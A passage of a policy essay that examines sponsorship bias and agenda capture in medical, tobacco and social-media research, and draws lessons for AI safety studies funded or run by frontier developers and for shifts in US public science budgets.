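The bias can also run in the opposite direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* examines research on cholesterol-lowering drugs before human trials. Studies without industry money reported an average effect of 1.99, compared with 0.73 on the same scale for those funded only by industry, although there were only three of the latter. A plausible explanation is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials wants to know if the drug works, while an academic gains from a striking result. A frontier developer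 testing a model before release also has good reason to want the truth, but its incentives change when it decides what to tell the public.

### Better studies or better products

Companies can reply that they get favourable results because they run better trials, or because they only pay to test products that already look promising. In either case, the results would be accurate.

Cochrane checked whether poor methods explain the gap between sponsored and non-industry results. The two groups of studies did not differ in how they assigned patients to treatments, how many patients they lost track of, or how selectively they reported outcomes. Sponsored studies were 1.25 times as likely to have satisfactory blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. Poor methods therefore cannot explain the gap. Good blinding should not produce it either,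 since blinding generally makes it harder for a treatment to look better than it is.

The second possibility is harder to dismiss. A company that drops its weak drugs early will get good results from honest trials of the rest, which may account for some of the 1.27. But this would not explain why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98, from six papers), since testing a better drug is no reason for researchers to write conclusions that go beyond the data.

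Selection of products is also ruled out when every review assesses the same one, as the passive smoking reviews did with tobacco smoke. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) made a similar comparison of 17 systematic reviews on whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Five of the six conclusions from reviews with ties to food companies were that the evidence did not establish a link, compared with two of the twelve from other reviews, a fivefold difference (95% CI 1.29 to 19.34). The reviews did not all include the same studies, but that is partly what the comparison should capture, since reviewers use judgement in choosing what to include.

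This evidence doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, because a tobacco company could have looked for scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was dangerous.

### Four ways to a favourable finding

A developer that wants to show its model will not help people make biological weapons could publish a reassuring result without inventing any data.

A developer could pick an easy comparison, such as its own model from two years ago, and report that its new model is a large improvement. Drug trials can similarly make a drug look better than it is by testing it against a poor alternative, or against a good one at the wrong dose. Peer reviewers who know the field can catch this because the paper has to state what the comparison was.

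It could also choose a convenient outcome. For example, it might count how often the model refuses plainly worded requests, when it matters more whether a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Reviewers can see which outcome a paper uses, but they tend to accept whatever is normal in their field. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared statins with other drugs. All but three reported only surrogate outcomes, such as cholesterol levels, rather than the outcomes patients care about, such as heart attacks. About half of those trials disclosed industry funding, so the practice was also common among trials that did not. A reviewer would therefore have had little reason to object to any single trial.

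Reviewers cannot assess unpublished results. If a developer runs five sets of tests and writes up the best two, reviewers see only those two. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes a German research facility that Philip Morris bought in 1970. Its coordinator reported findings to company executives, who decided which to release. The studies they withheld included evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.

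Published studies can also omit data. In the 1990s tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study that they hoped would discredit earlier evidence on passive smoking, and a consultant to the industry published it as sole author. Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had kept the original data. According to Bero, Yano showed ten years later that the published analysis had left out some of the data and that the full set changed the conclusion.

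Finally, the developer could describe mixed results generously, for instance by calling the model "robust" in the summary when it failed one test in eight. Reviewers can catch this by comparing the conclusions with the results, but they evidently miss much of it, given the mismatch Cochrane found between the two in the medical literature.

Bero reports that peer-reviewed studies of passive smoking were of better quality than papers from conference proceedings, regardless of who funded them. But after Barnes and Bero controlled for industry ties, peer-reviewed review articles were no less likely than those without peer review to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. When the Cochrane review came out, Bero, a co-author, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

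### Industrial selection

All four methods require somebody to make a self-serving choice. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, show that a field can become biased even if nobody makes one. A sponsor only has to find researchers whose honest methods already tend to produce results it likes, then help them do more work.

The main case is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, a common cause of sudden cardiac death. In the late 1970s, it therefore seemed likely that the drugs would save lives. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged drugs by whether patients survived, which takes years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which takes days or weeks. Drug companies funded the faster method. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously,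 the companies cancelled his contracts.

Morganroth held the same views before and after receiving company money. But researchers with company funding published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels at the US drug regulator, and their measure became the default even among scientists without industry funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands, or possibly hundreds of thousands, of people.

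Holman and Bruner tested the idea with a computer simulation of 20 researchers who want only the truth. The researchers compare two treatments, with success rates of 50% and 45%. They share their data and update their beliefs rationally, but their methods differ, so the worse treatment looks better to some of them than it is. A sponsor pays for extra trials by anyone whose method makes the worse treatment look good enough. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns the method of someone already there, most likely someone productive.

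Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better treatment. The effect disappeared when every researcher used the same method, because the sponsor then had nobody to favour.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred teams test an AI model that has a dangerous fault, and each team publishes one paper a year. Half use a sensitive test that finds the fault 60% of the time, and half use a weaker test that finds it 20% of the time. A sponsor then doubles the output of the teams using the weaker test. Later, new teams replace all the old ones. They copy the old teams' methods in proportion to how much each method's users had published, and the sponsor keeps doubling the output of anyone using the weaker test.

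| Stage | Teams using the sensitive / weaker test | Papers from each group | Papers that report the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sponsor | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 40% |
| Sponsor doubles the output of the second group | 50 / 50 | 50 / 100 | 33% |
| New teams copy methods, and the doubling continues | 33 / 67 | 33 / 133 | 28% |

After another round of copying, the share would be about 24%, and it would keep falling towards 20%. Someone who reads the whole literature would be more reassured after each round, even though the model is as dangerous as before and every paper is honest.

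Holman and Bruner found that public funding can worsen or reduce this bias, depending on how the funder chooses researchers. In their simulation, an agency that funded the most productive researchers made the bias worse, because the sponsor had already helped to make them productive. An agency that ignored sponsored work when it judged productivity made the group more accurate. The funder's choice also matters in the invented example. Suppose that an agency can pay for 50 more papers at the second stage. The share of papers that report the fault drops from 33% to 30% if the most prolific teams get all 50, but rises to 35% if the agency spreads them evenly among the teams.

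Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the sponsor in this simulation knows in advance what each researcher's method will tend to find, which no real company does. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the sponsor starts without this knowledge and learns from the results it pays for. The sponsor still pulled the scientists away from the truth, and did so more easily when their methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made this harder. They suggest that agencies consider lotteries, normally among proposals that have already passed a quality check.

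They also doubt that an agency could discount sponsored work in practice, because researchers often fail to disclose sponsorship.

Simulations like these show that a mechanism is possible, but they can't measure how common it is. They also leave out some of the ways science corrects itself. For example, several researchers with company funding played leading roles in the trial that exposed the heart drugs, although that correction came only after doctors had prescribed the drugs widely.

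### Undisclosed ties in technology research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same patterns also occur in research on social media and AI. It relies on selected examples, mostly about social media, and has no pooled effect size like Cochrane's, but the examples are specific enough to be useful.

Standards of proof can differ between research on a product's benefits and research on its harms. In research on whether Facebook improves well-being, Meta accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, a lenient threshold that means a less than 10% chance of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which academics ran together with Meta, used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. One of these found that people who left the platform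 were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and the adjusted figure was 0.076, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the threshold Meta had used for benefits.

Correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the election researchers had no obligation to copy a laxer standard from elsewhere. But peer review can miss the double standard, because a reviewer sees one paper at a time and might find each threshold acceptable. It becomes visible only when someone compares the papers.

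A study of crowd-sourced fact-checks on Twitter found a meaningful reduction in engagement with misleading posts after a note appeared on them, but most of the sharing had already happened by then. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the study would have reached a very different conclusion if it had also counted shares from before the note.

Another problem with the election research was that Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms during the study. These reduced how much of that content users saw. The company had not disclosed this when the first results appeared, so no reviewer could have spotted the problem. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare it to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution. An AI developer could do something similar by giving evaluators a version of a model with safeguards that customers do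 not get.

Their evidence on hidden funding is indirect. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand recipients of its grants or fellowships, but a search of OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge money from the company. The gap may reflect undisclosed funding, but it can't be used to calculate a rate of non-disclosure, because a student on a fellowship may publish nothing while a professor may write ten papers from one grant.

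Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found academics who named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests. Others edited or reviewed research concerning a company that had given them substantial funding. The team attributes this to loose norms and a lack of awareness, and does not accuse the researchers of deliberate concealment.

Medicine has had longer to work on disclosure and still does it badly. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* found that only 20 of the 95 statin trials that declared industry funding explained what the sponsor had done. In 19 of those 20, the sponsor had taken some part, such as supplying the drug, analysing the data or helping to write the paper. However, medical journals commonly require researchers to register a trial before it starts, which makes missing results easier to notice, while journals that publish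 technology research usually have no such requirement.

### When the public pays the developer

The premise that sponsorship biases research findings is well supported for private sponsors, but it applies less directly when a government funds a frontier developer. In the classic case, a company with something to sell pays an outside researcher who may not be biased. If a public agency funded a frontier developer, the developer doing the research would be the one with a stake in the findings.

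Some of the medical evidence already covers research carried out by companies with a stake in the results. Cochrane counts a study as sponsored if a company paid for it or carried it out, but does not give separate results for the two. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* comes closer to separating them. It covers 409 trials, all with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with an author who worked in industry and 78.8% of those without one. They also favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those that also had other funders.

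These figures suggest that the stake of whoever does the research matters, and that outside money may reduce its influence without removing it. They cannot prove either, because trials with industry authors are probably often the same ones that industry alone funded, and companies may prefer to keep their most promising products to themselves.

An AI developer would likewise have a stake in the results of publicly funded research on its own models. If an agency gave a developer $2 million to study whether its model deceives users, the staff doing the work would still depend on a company that would lose customers if the study found that it did. They could choose an easy comparison or a convenient outcome to measure, and the company's restrictions on what employees may publish would still apply.

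Public funding of AI research could also select for certain methods. If an agency rewards speed and output, it will tend to favour the research organisations with the most compute, and frontier developers have far more of it than universities do. Their methods would fill more of the literature, and young researchers would have more reason to learn them. Even if nobody intended it, the developers' compute would then have the same effect as the sponsor's money in Holman and Bruner's simulation. This is an inference from a model.

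The sponsor's power to punish does not carry over from drug industry funding to public funding. Drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts when his findings became inconvenient. A public agency loses no sales when a model fails a test, so it can keep funding the work. It can also require grant recipients to register their studies and publish the results in full, which a company funding research on its own product has little reason to do.

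A public agency that funds research may not be neutral. In their nutrition study, Lesser and colleagues classed the US Department of Agriculture as "industry-associated" because it works with industry to promote particular foods. An agency that has built a flagship programme around a developer's models could be in a similar position.

The risk of sponsorship bias also depends on the subject of the research. A developer that helps a national laboratory design a reactor has no obvious interest in which design turns out best, so bias is not much of a concern there. But it does have an interest in any claim about how much its model sped up the work. Separately, a developer could influence which questions researchers ask, which can be a problem even when every answer is accurate.

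Company credits for public scientists, like those pledged to the Genesis Mission, are much closer to the classic case of sponsorship bias, because a private company sponsors research that an outside scientist performs. If the scientist uses a developer's credits to test whether that developer's model is safe, the arrangement has all the elements of the medical studies, including a sponsor that can decline to renew its support.

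It is unclear how strong the effect would be. Lesser and colleagues, for example, counted declared funding but not gifts of supplies, the nearest equivalent to credits. The effect would also depend on who chooses the recipients. A developer that picks them can favour scientists whose methods suit it, as the drug companies did. When the Department of Energy picks the projects and then gives the winners access to company models, the developer loses most of that power, although it can still decide whether to offer the credits again next year.

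## Agenda capture and the choice of research questions

A developer can influence safety research without changing any results by affecting which studies researchers do. The argument's third premise is that researchers with ties to an interested party avoid questions whose answers the party would not welcome. Across a field, this avoidance becomes agenda capture, in which an interested party influences which questions researchers study, even if all their answers are honest.

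Three things have to be true before anyone can say that a company has captured an agenda:

- Research tied to the company covers different questions from other research, and the difference suits the company.
- The tie caused the difference. Researchers may have changed their plans, or the company may have given more money to people who already preferred convenient questions.
- Nobody else fills the gap. A question that companies avoid is not neglected if universities study it well.

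Counting papers by topic can show whether research topics differ, but showing what caused the difference is much harder. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues argue in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) that proving a company's influence would require showing that researchers would have asked other questions, or discussed their results differently, without its involvement. They suggest comparing periods or subfields in which companies were more and less active.

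### Accurate studies and a misleading literature

Sponsorship bias leads researchers to give different answers to the same question, so other scientists can expose it by repeating the work. Repeating the work, however many times, may not expose agenda capture, because agenda capture affects which questions researchers study.

In food research, for example, Alice Fabbri, then at the University of Sydney, and colleagues examined projects funded by Coca-Cola and Mars, according to *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research*. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that about 40% of the projects focused on lack of physical activity and 10% on highly processed food. A health minister might read 100 correct studies with that mix of topics in a country where inactivity and processed food cause equal amounts of obesity. Having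 seen four times as many papers about inactivity, the minister might wrongly conclude that it is the bigger cause and build cycle paths instead of taxing soft drinks. Repeating the studies would not reveal the mistake, because all of their results are correct.

Companies can mislead people about something important by funding and sharing accurate research, a technique O'Connor and Freeborn call industrial distraction in their 2025 paper of the same name. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give several examples. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, fossil fuel companies sponsored work on personal carbon footprints, and firearms lobbyists emphasised mental health as a cause of gun violence. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so nobody could have refuted that research. Meta has similarly published findings that Facebook helps people grieve, improves well-being and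 increases voter turnout. These findings may all be true, but they leave out Facebook's other effects.

A company can also influence an agenda by refusing to fund certain questions. The Council for Tobacco Research, which cigarette companies set up, said in 1986 that it had given independent scientists more than $130 million, leading to nearly 2,600 papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that most of the council's money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects were usually lawyers, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive.

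Distraction and refusal of this kind are deliberate, but agenda capture can also be unintentional. A company that funds only work relevant to its products will still leave some questions unfunded.

### Evidence from health and social media

The broadest evidence from outside AI is a 2018 scoping review by Fabbri and colleagues, which maps the research on the subject without combining it into a single estimate. The team searched three databases for studies from any field up to September 2017, checked reference lists and consulted experts. They excluded studies that dealt only with how sponsors affect methods or results. Of the 36 remaining articles, 19 showed that industry tends to prioritise products, processes or activities that it can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). For example, a company might fund research on a weight-loss drug rather than on walking, which it can't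 sell.

Those 19 studies compared the topics of research with different sponsors. They are good evidence of a pattern, but they did not follow researchers over time, so they cannot show whether the money changed anyone's plans. Another seven articles analysed companies' internal documents and described how industries reshaped whole fields by favouring topics that supported their legal and political positions. This is the best evidence of cause in the review, because the documents record what the companies were trying to do. It may not be typical, though, because the tobacco documents became public through lawsuits, and an industry that is sued over its products has more to hide than most.

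The remaining ten articles used surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities. These self-reports are not reliable evidence of how much influence sponsors have, because, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out, researchers may overlook outside influences on their own agendas. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* also cites earlier studies with conflicting findings on whether industry ties skew academic research at all.

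Research on social media is a closer parallel to AI, since the companies control much of the data and fund academics. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Fewer than half of the papers with such ties disclosed them.

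The team sorted the papers into five topics. If ties made no difference to topic, about half the papers on each would have had one. That was the case for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation, and rarer in research on the platforms' own dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harms from their design.

This partly supports agenda capture. Companies have an interest in blaming users for misinformation, but Meta also has an interest in avoiding research on teenagers' mental health, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no shortage of researchers with ties in that area. They did not test whether those researchers reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. They also could not tell whether companies had changed scientists' priorities or had chosen scientists who already shared the companies'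 priorities. The second possibility, which Holman and Bruner described as industrial selection, could skew a field just as much.

Influence can also spread to researchers without ties through editors, who help decide which questions appear in leading journals. About a third of the academic editors the team identified had recent ties themselves.

### What AI companies and universities study

Frontier developers have good commercial reasons to study some safety questions. A model that invents facts loses customers. Misuse, such as criminals using a model to write malware, brings bad publicity and demands for regulation. Alignment research, which aims to make models behave as people intend, makes those models more useful. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) credits alignment research with helping to make OpenAI's and Anthropic's products prominent.

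Developers have less reason to publish research on harms that appear after release, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, because the findings could help someone sue them. A study of a developer's safety culture might embarrass its managers. Research on whether to build a model at all could support abandoning the company's next product.

Strauss and colleagues provide the best available data for checking these expectations. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used keywords and a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper came from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

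They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight areas of risk in real-world use. Papers in these areas made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The percentages below are calculated from their counts, as shares of all of each group's generative AI papers.

| Area, with examples of what the search covered | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (invented facts, coding errors) | 1.6% | 0.8% |
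| Misinformation (including spam and phishing) | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medicine (hospitals, clinicians) | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure (audits, testing standards) | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Behaviour (persuasion, flattery, addiction) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Commerce (advertising, hiring) | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, which fits the prediction well. Without accuracy, the overall gap widens to roughly 3% against 5%. Alignment also fits, since it and pre-release model testing dominated the companies' safety research.

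The evidence on misuse is less clear. Strauss and colleagues found that when companies disclose risks, they focus almost entirely on malicious use. Yet companies published proportionately far fewer papers than universities did on spam, phishing and disinformation, which are all forms of misuse. Companies may prefer to handle such cases through security teams and occasional public reports.

The results for harms after release support the premise less than the headline figures suggest. Audits, persuasion and copyright are awkward subjects for a developer, but companies gave them about the same share of their papers as universities did. The larger gap in medicine has an innocent explanation, since only about a quarter of the medical papers counted as safety research and universities with medical schools naturally write more about hospitals. Several rows also rest on fewer than ten company papers,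 so a few papers could change the results.

The more serious problem for many of these topics is that hardly anyone studied them. Strauss and colleagues found no papers in either group on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. One likely reason is that outsiders cannot see how people use a company's products, and this lack of data can leave a question unanswered even when no researcher is avoiding it.

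Universities fill a clear gap in research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats people differently because of their race or income. This work is far more prominent in academic research than in company research. If universities lost the money for it, the companies would probably not take it over, judging by what they publish.

None of the eight areas covers a developer's safety culture or the decision to build a model. The prediction that companies avoid these subjects is plausible, but this study cannot test it. A count of published papers also cannot show what companies study privately or decide not to study. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, Meta employees told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data, including data about children using its virtual reality devices. Meta says any deletion of such data would have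 been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right, Meta avoided the question before it had any results to suppress.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that advanced AI threatens human survival. Researchers who hold that belief might choose to work on alignment even if it earned their employer nothing, and the paper counts cannot separate the two motives.

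### Money, attention and dependence

Companies might also affect what other researchers study by paying them, by attracting more attention than they do or by supplying their tools.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify who funded 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Companies had funded 10% of the papers, and public and nonprofit bodies 51%. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those that acknowledged none. Academics who want an audience therefore have some reason to work on what companies fund.

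The relationship between funding type and citations is weak, however. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 and take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives less than 2%. Companies may also pick researchers who would have been widely cited anyway, or fund tools that many people cite because they use them.

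Their evidence that company-funded research is narrower is also modest. Company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 72% for unfunded papers. Their references were about three months more recent, on average, than those in unfunded papers. Company-funded papers cited one another more than other papers cited them, but this tendency to cite within the group was even stronger in the other two groups. None of these measures separates safety from other subjects, so they cannot show whether companies drew researchers away from awkward safety questions.

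Concern about academics' ties to technology companies predates the current models. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla looked into the funding of 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had. That number rose to 32 when the study also counted past jobs and support during graduate training.

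That last figure counts even an internship years earlier as a tie. The 58% is the same as for AI professors in general (48 out of 83), so there is no sign that companies were singling out critics. Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare the research questions of professors with and without ties. They say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence academia, and argue that money can affect research without that intent.

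Dependence on companies' tools may matter more, because it also affects researchers who receive no money. Aitken and colleagues read a random sample of 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a major conference on language technology, and recorded where each paper's models, data sets and points of comparison came from. Eighty-seven papers used at least one existing model, and companies had produced nearly all of these models. Most of the important sources from 2022 had a company author, although companies had contributed to only 13.3% of papers in the field's main archive that year.

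The 13.3% may be too low a benchmark, since 44 of the 100 papers in the sample had a company author. But the dependence on company models is real whichever benchmark one uses. It could narrow the research agenda, because a doctoral student with a free model and a ready-made test will tend to choose a question they can answer with those tools. Aitken and colleagues state that their results do not prove capture, and they did not compare the questions researchers asked before and after they came to depend on companies.

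### Reasons to welcome a company's agenda

Influence over a research agenda is not always harmful, and alignment research is the best example in the developers' favor. In Strauss and colleagues' data, safety and reliability made up 16% of company research and 12% of university research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Strauss and colleagues, who criticize the focus on catastrophic risk, say that concern about it spread through the companies before reaching universities. If the concern is justified, the developers took up an important problem that most academics had neglected.

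This is a strong reply to the claim that developers care about safety only for show. It is a weaker reason to let them set the agenda, because their interests and the public's largely coincide on alignment, while the premise is about questions on which the two conflict.

Company money can also widen the range of topics academics study. Aitken and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that professors with industry funding published more and that the money let them explore more novel and interesting topics. The funding may not have caused the higher output, since companies may have chosen professors who were already productive. Higher output also would not prevent agenda capture if all the extra papers were on subjects convenient to the sponsor. But the finding about novel topics is evidence against agenda capture, since it suggests that some researchers have more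 freedom with a sponsor than without one.

Public funders have agendas too. In *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science*, Kirkham (2022) calls the grant system a form of censorship because senior academics decide what junior ones may study. A government that wants faster AI development may not be eager to fund research on whether to slow it down.

Public and company agendas can also merge. Kirkham argues that public agencies often favour applicants who already have an industry partner, which gives companies some say over who wins. Microsoft Research was listed as a partner on more than £340 million of British public grants, though Kirkham offers no data on how this affected the choice of topics. Similarly, the Department of Energy required an industry partner for the Genesis Mission's large awards. A team that wants to study a company's failures may struggle to find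 a partner for this kind of publicly funded award.

### If funding moved from universities to developers

Suppose an agency moved enough money for 1,000 company papers on generative AI to replace 1,000 university papers. If each group kept its usual mix of topics, the paper counts suggest there would be roughly 40 more papers on safety and reliability. Among all the papers, including those not counted as safety research, about 8 more would deal with accuracy, 10 fewer with misinformation and 9 fewer with medicine. The numbers for audits and persuasion would barely change.

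On these figures alone, an agency that cared mainly about alignment might consider this a good exchange, but one that cared about bias or misinformation would not. This comparison rests on the assumptions that a company paper costs the same as a university paper and that public money would not change what developers study. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, since an agency can specify the question in a contract and pay only for work that addresses it.

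A research contract with a developer would help least in studying the developer's own safety culture and its decision to build a model. The employees doing the research would be judging their own managers or deciding whether their next project should go ahead.

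## What outside researchers lose when public money moves

If a developer slants its findings or chooses convenient research questions, the damage is limited as long as outside researchers can still do the work properly. The argument's fourth premise is that they could not if public money moved to developers, because independent safety scrutiny needs that money and no other source would replace what was lost.

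### New money and moved money

Suppose Congress gives a frontier developer $500 million. If it raises the science budget by that amount, no outside researchers lose grants, although the developer might use the money to hire some of them. If it instead takes the money from existing programmes, agencies have to reject researchers they would otherwise have funded, which directly reduces outside research capacity.

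The American government is mostly moving existing research money at present. Michael Kratsios told the House science committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, while the government spent $5 billion on AI for science. Scientific American reported that this money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. Frontier developers seem to get little of it, since universities and national laboratories lead most Genesis awards. But losing a grant harms a researcher who studies chatbots just as much when the money goes to a fusion project instead of a developer.

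NSF's recent funding shows how a new priority can take money from older ones. In 2022 Congress authorised $20 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at NSF and $61 billion for the rest of the agency, but the extra money never arrived. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's research account was $7,176.5 million in both 2024 and 2026, while the amount going to the technology directorate rose by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates, which include computer science, lost $860 million, or 16%, and social science lost 40%.

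The technology directorate's gain accounts for only about a third of that loss. Most of the rest went to cross-agency programmes, running costs and polar research. The companies that benefit are mainly small, because the law reserves part of the directorate's budget for small businesses (41% in 2025). The transfer therefore did little for frontier developers, but it shows that money Congress promises as an addition can end up coming out of the older directorates' budgets. Congress had also told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5% from its 2024 level, but all six older ones fell further.

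### The 2027 budget

The administration requested $3,963.2 million for NSF for 2027, 54.7% less than the $8,750.0 million NSF received for 2026. Press and advocacy accounts put the proposed cut at 54% or 55%. The official request is NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), and *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, compares it with earlier budgets.

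NSF estimated that on this budget it would fund 7% of competitive proposals instead of 18%. The number of people it supports, including students and teachers, would fall from more than 305,000 in 2025 to around 94,000, according to a statement on the Ecological Society of America's website (ESA, 2026).

Congress is unlikely to go that far. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted that it rejected a similar request for $3.9 billion the year before. This time House appropriators backed $7 billion, a 20% cut, while Senate appropriators drafted a small increase to about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation.

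Neither figure was law in early December 2026. Agencies were operating under a stopgap, which expires on 11 December according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026). *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), proposed by Representative Tom Cole, would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027 without settling NSF's budget for the year.

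Even a generous budget does not guarantee grants. Over the past year, NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). In 2025 NSF awarded 8,377 grants, 21% fewer than in 2024, according to the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE, 2026). So outside researchers have already lost grants, whatever Congress decides about 2027.

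The request affects AI safety work in several ways, and one of them is an increase:

- **NSF's AI research.** The administration asked for $655.2 million, less than NSF planned to spend in 2025. In its request for 2026, NSF listed the explainability and robustness of AI decisions among the subjects this money supports. It also pays for ordinary work on language and computer vision, so the part that counts as scrutiny is probably small.
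- **Social science.** The administration wants to close NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, a natural home for research on whether chatbots manipulate people or make them emotionally dependent. Senate appropriators rejected the closure. The House bill is silent on it.
- **Government testing.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models for the Commerce Department, would get $27 million, up from about $11 million. The request includes 34 new AI staff.

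CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose budget would fall by 53.8%, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. That percentage overstates the damage, because two-thirds of the reduction comes from removing one-off projects that Congress added to the 2026 budget, and another $175 million comes from ending a programme that helps small manufacturers. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST.

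The administration would expand the government's own testing of AI models and shrink the academic research around it. CAISI's extra $16 million is a significant sum in a field this small, but a government evaluator cannot easily replace a critic who is free to study any question, no matter whom it annoys.

### What researchers do when a grant disappears

The best evidence on the effect of cuts comes from *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023), which followed researchers at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. It linked records of everyone paid from a research grant to patents, tax records and papers.

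The team looked for sudden funding cuts that had nothing to do with the researchers affected. Comparing researchers who had a lot of federal money with those who had little would have been misleading, because good researchers in promising fields attract more money and would probably have produced more anyway.

They divided federal research funding into narrow programmes, such as cardiovascular disease. They then picked the 61 programmes whose total funding fell by at least 40% in a single year, later recovered, and had not changed by more than 30% in either of the two years before the cut. Interviews and case studies suggested that such cuts typically happened because the government had decided to spend more on some other programme that year, and that which programmes lost money was arbitrary. This closely resembles the situation in the fourth premise.

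About 1,300 researchers had received more than half of their funding from one of these programmes. Babina and colleagues compared them with 16,700 researchers who relied on programmes that never had such a cut, and attributed the difference in how much the two groups changed to the cut. For example, if papers had fallen by 20% among the affected researchers and by 5% among the others, the cut would have accounted for 15 percentage points. They also adjusted for the lead researcher on each project and for anything that affected a whole university department in a given year, such as a hiring freeze.

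This method only works if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the cuts. Nobody can prove that, but several checks support it. The groups had similar funding and output before the cuts, with no sign of earlier divergence. Patenting and start-ups in the same technologies outside universities did not change, so the fields were not in decline. Federal funding also fell more than twice as much among researchers whose last grant was at least two years old, who were more likely to need a new one.

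| Outcome for affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal research money | −28% |
| Total research money | −14% |
| Private money, in fields that usually attract some | +29% |
| Papers | −15% |
| Papers on basic science | −26% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | Roughly doubled |
| Chance of starting or joining a brand-new high-tech company | −80% |
| Chance of working at a university | −30% |

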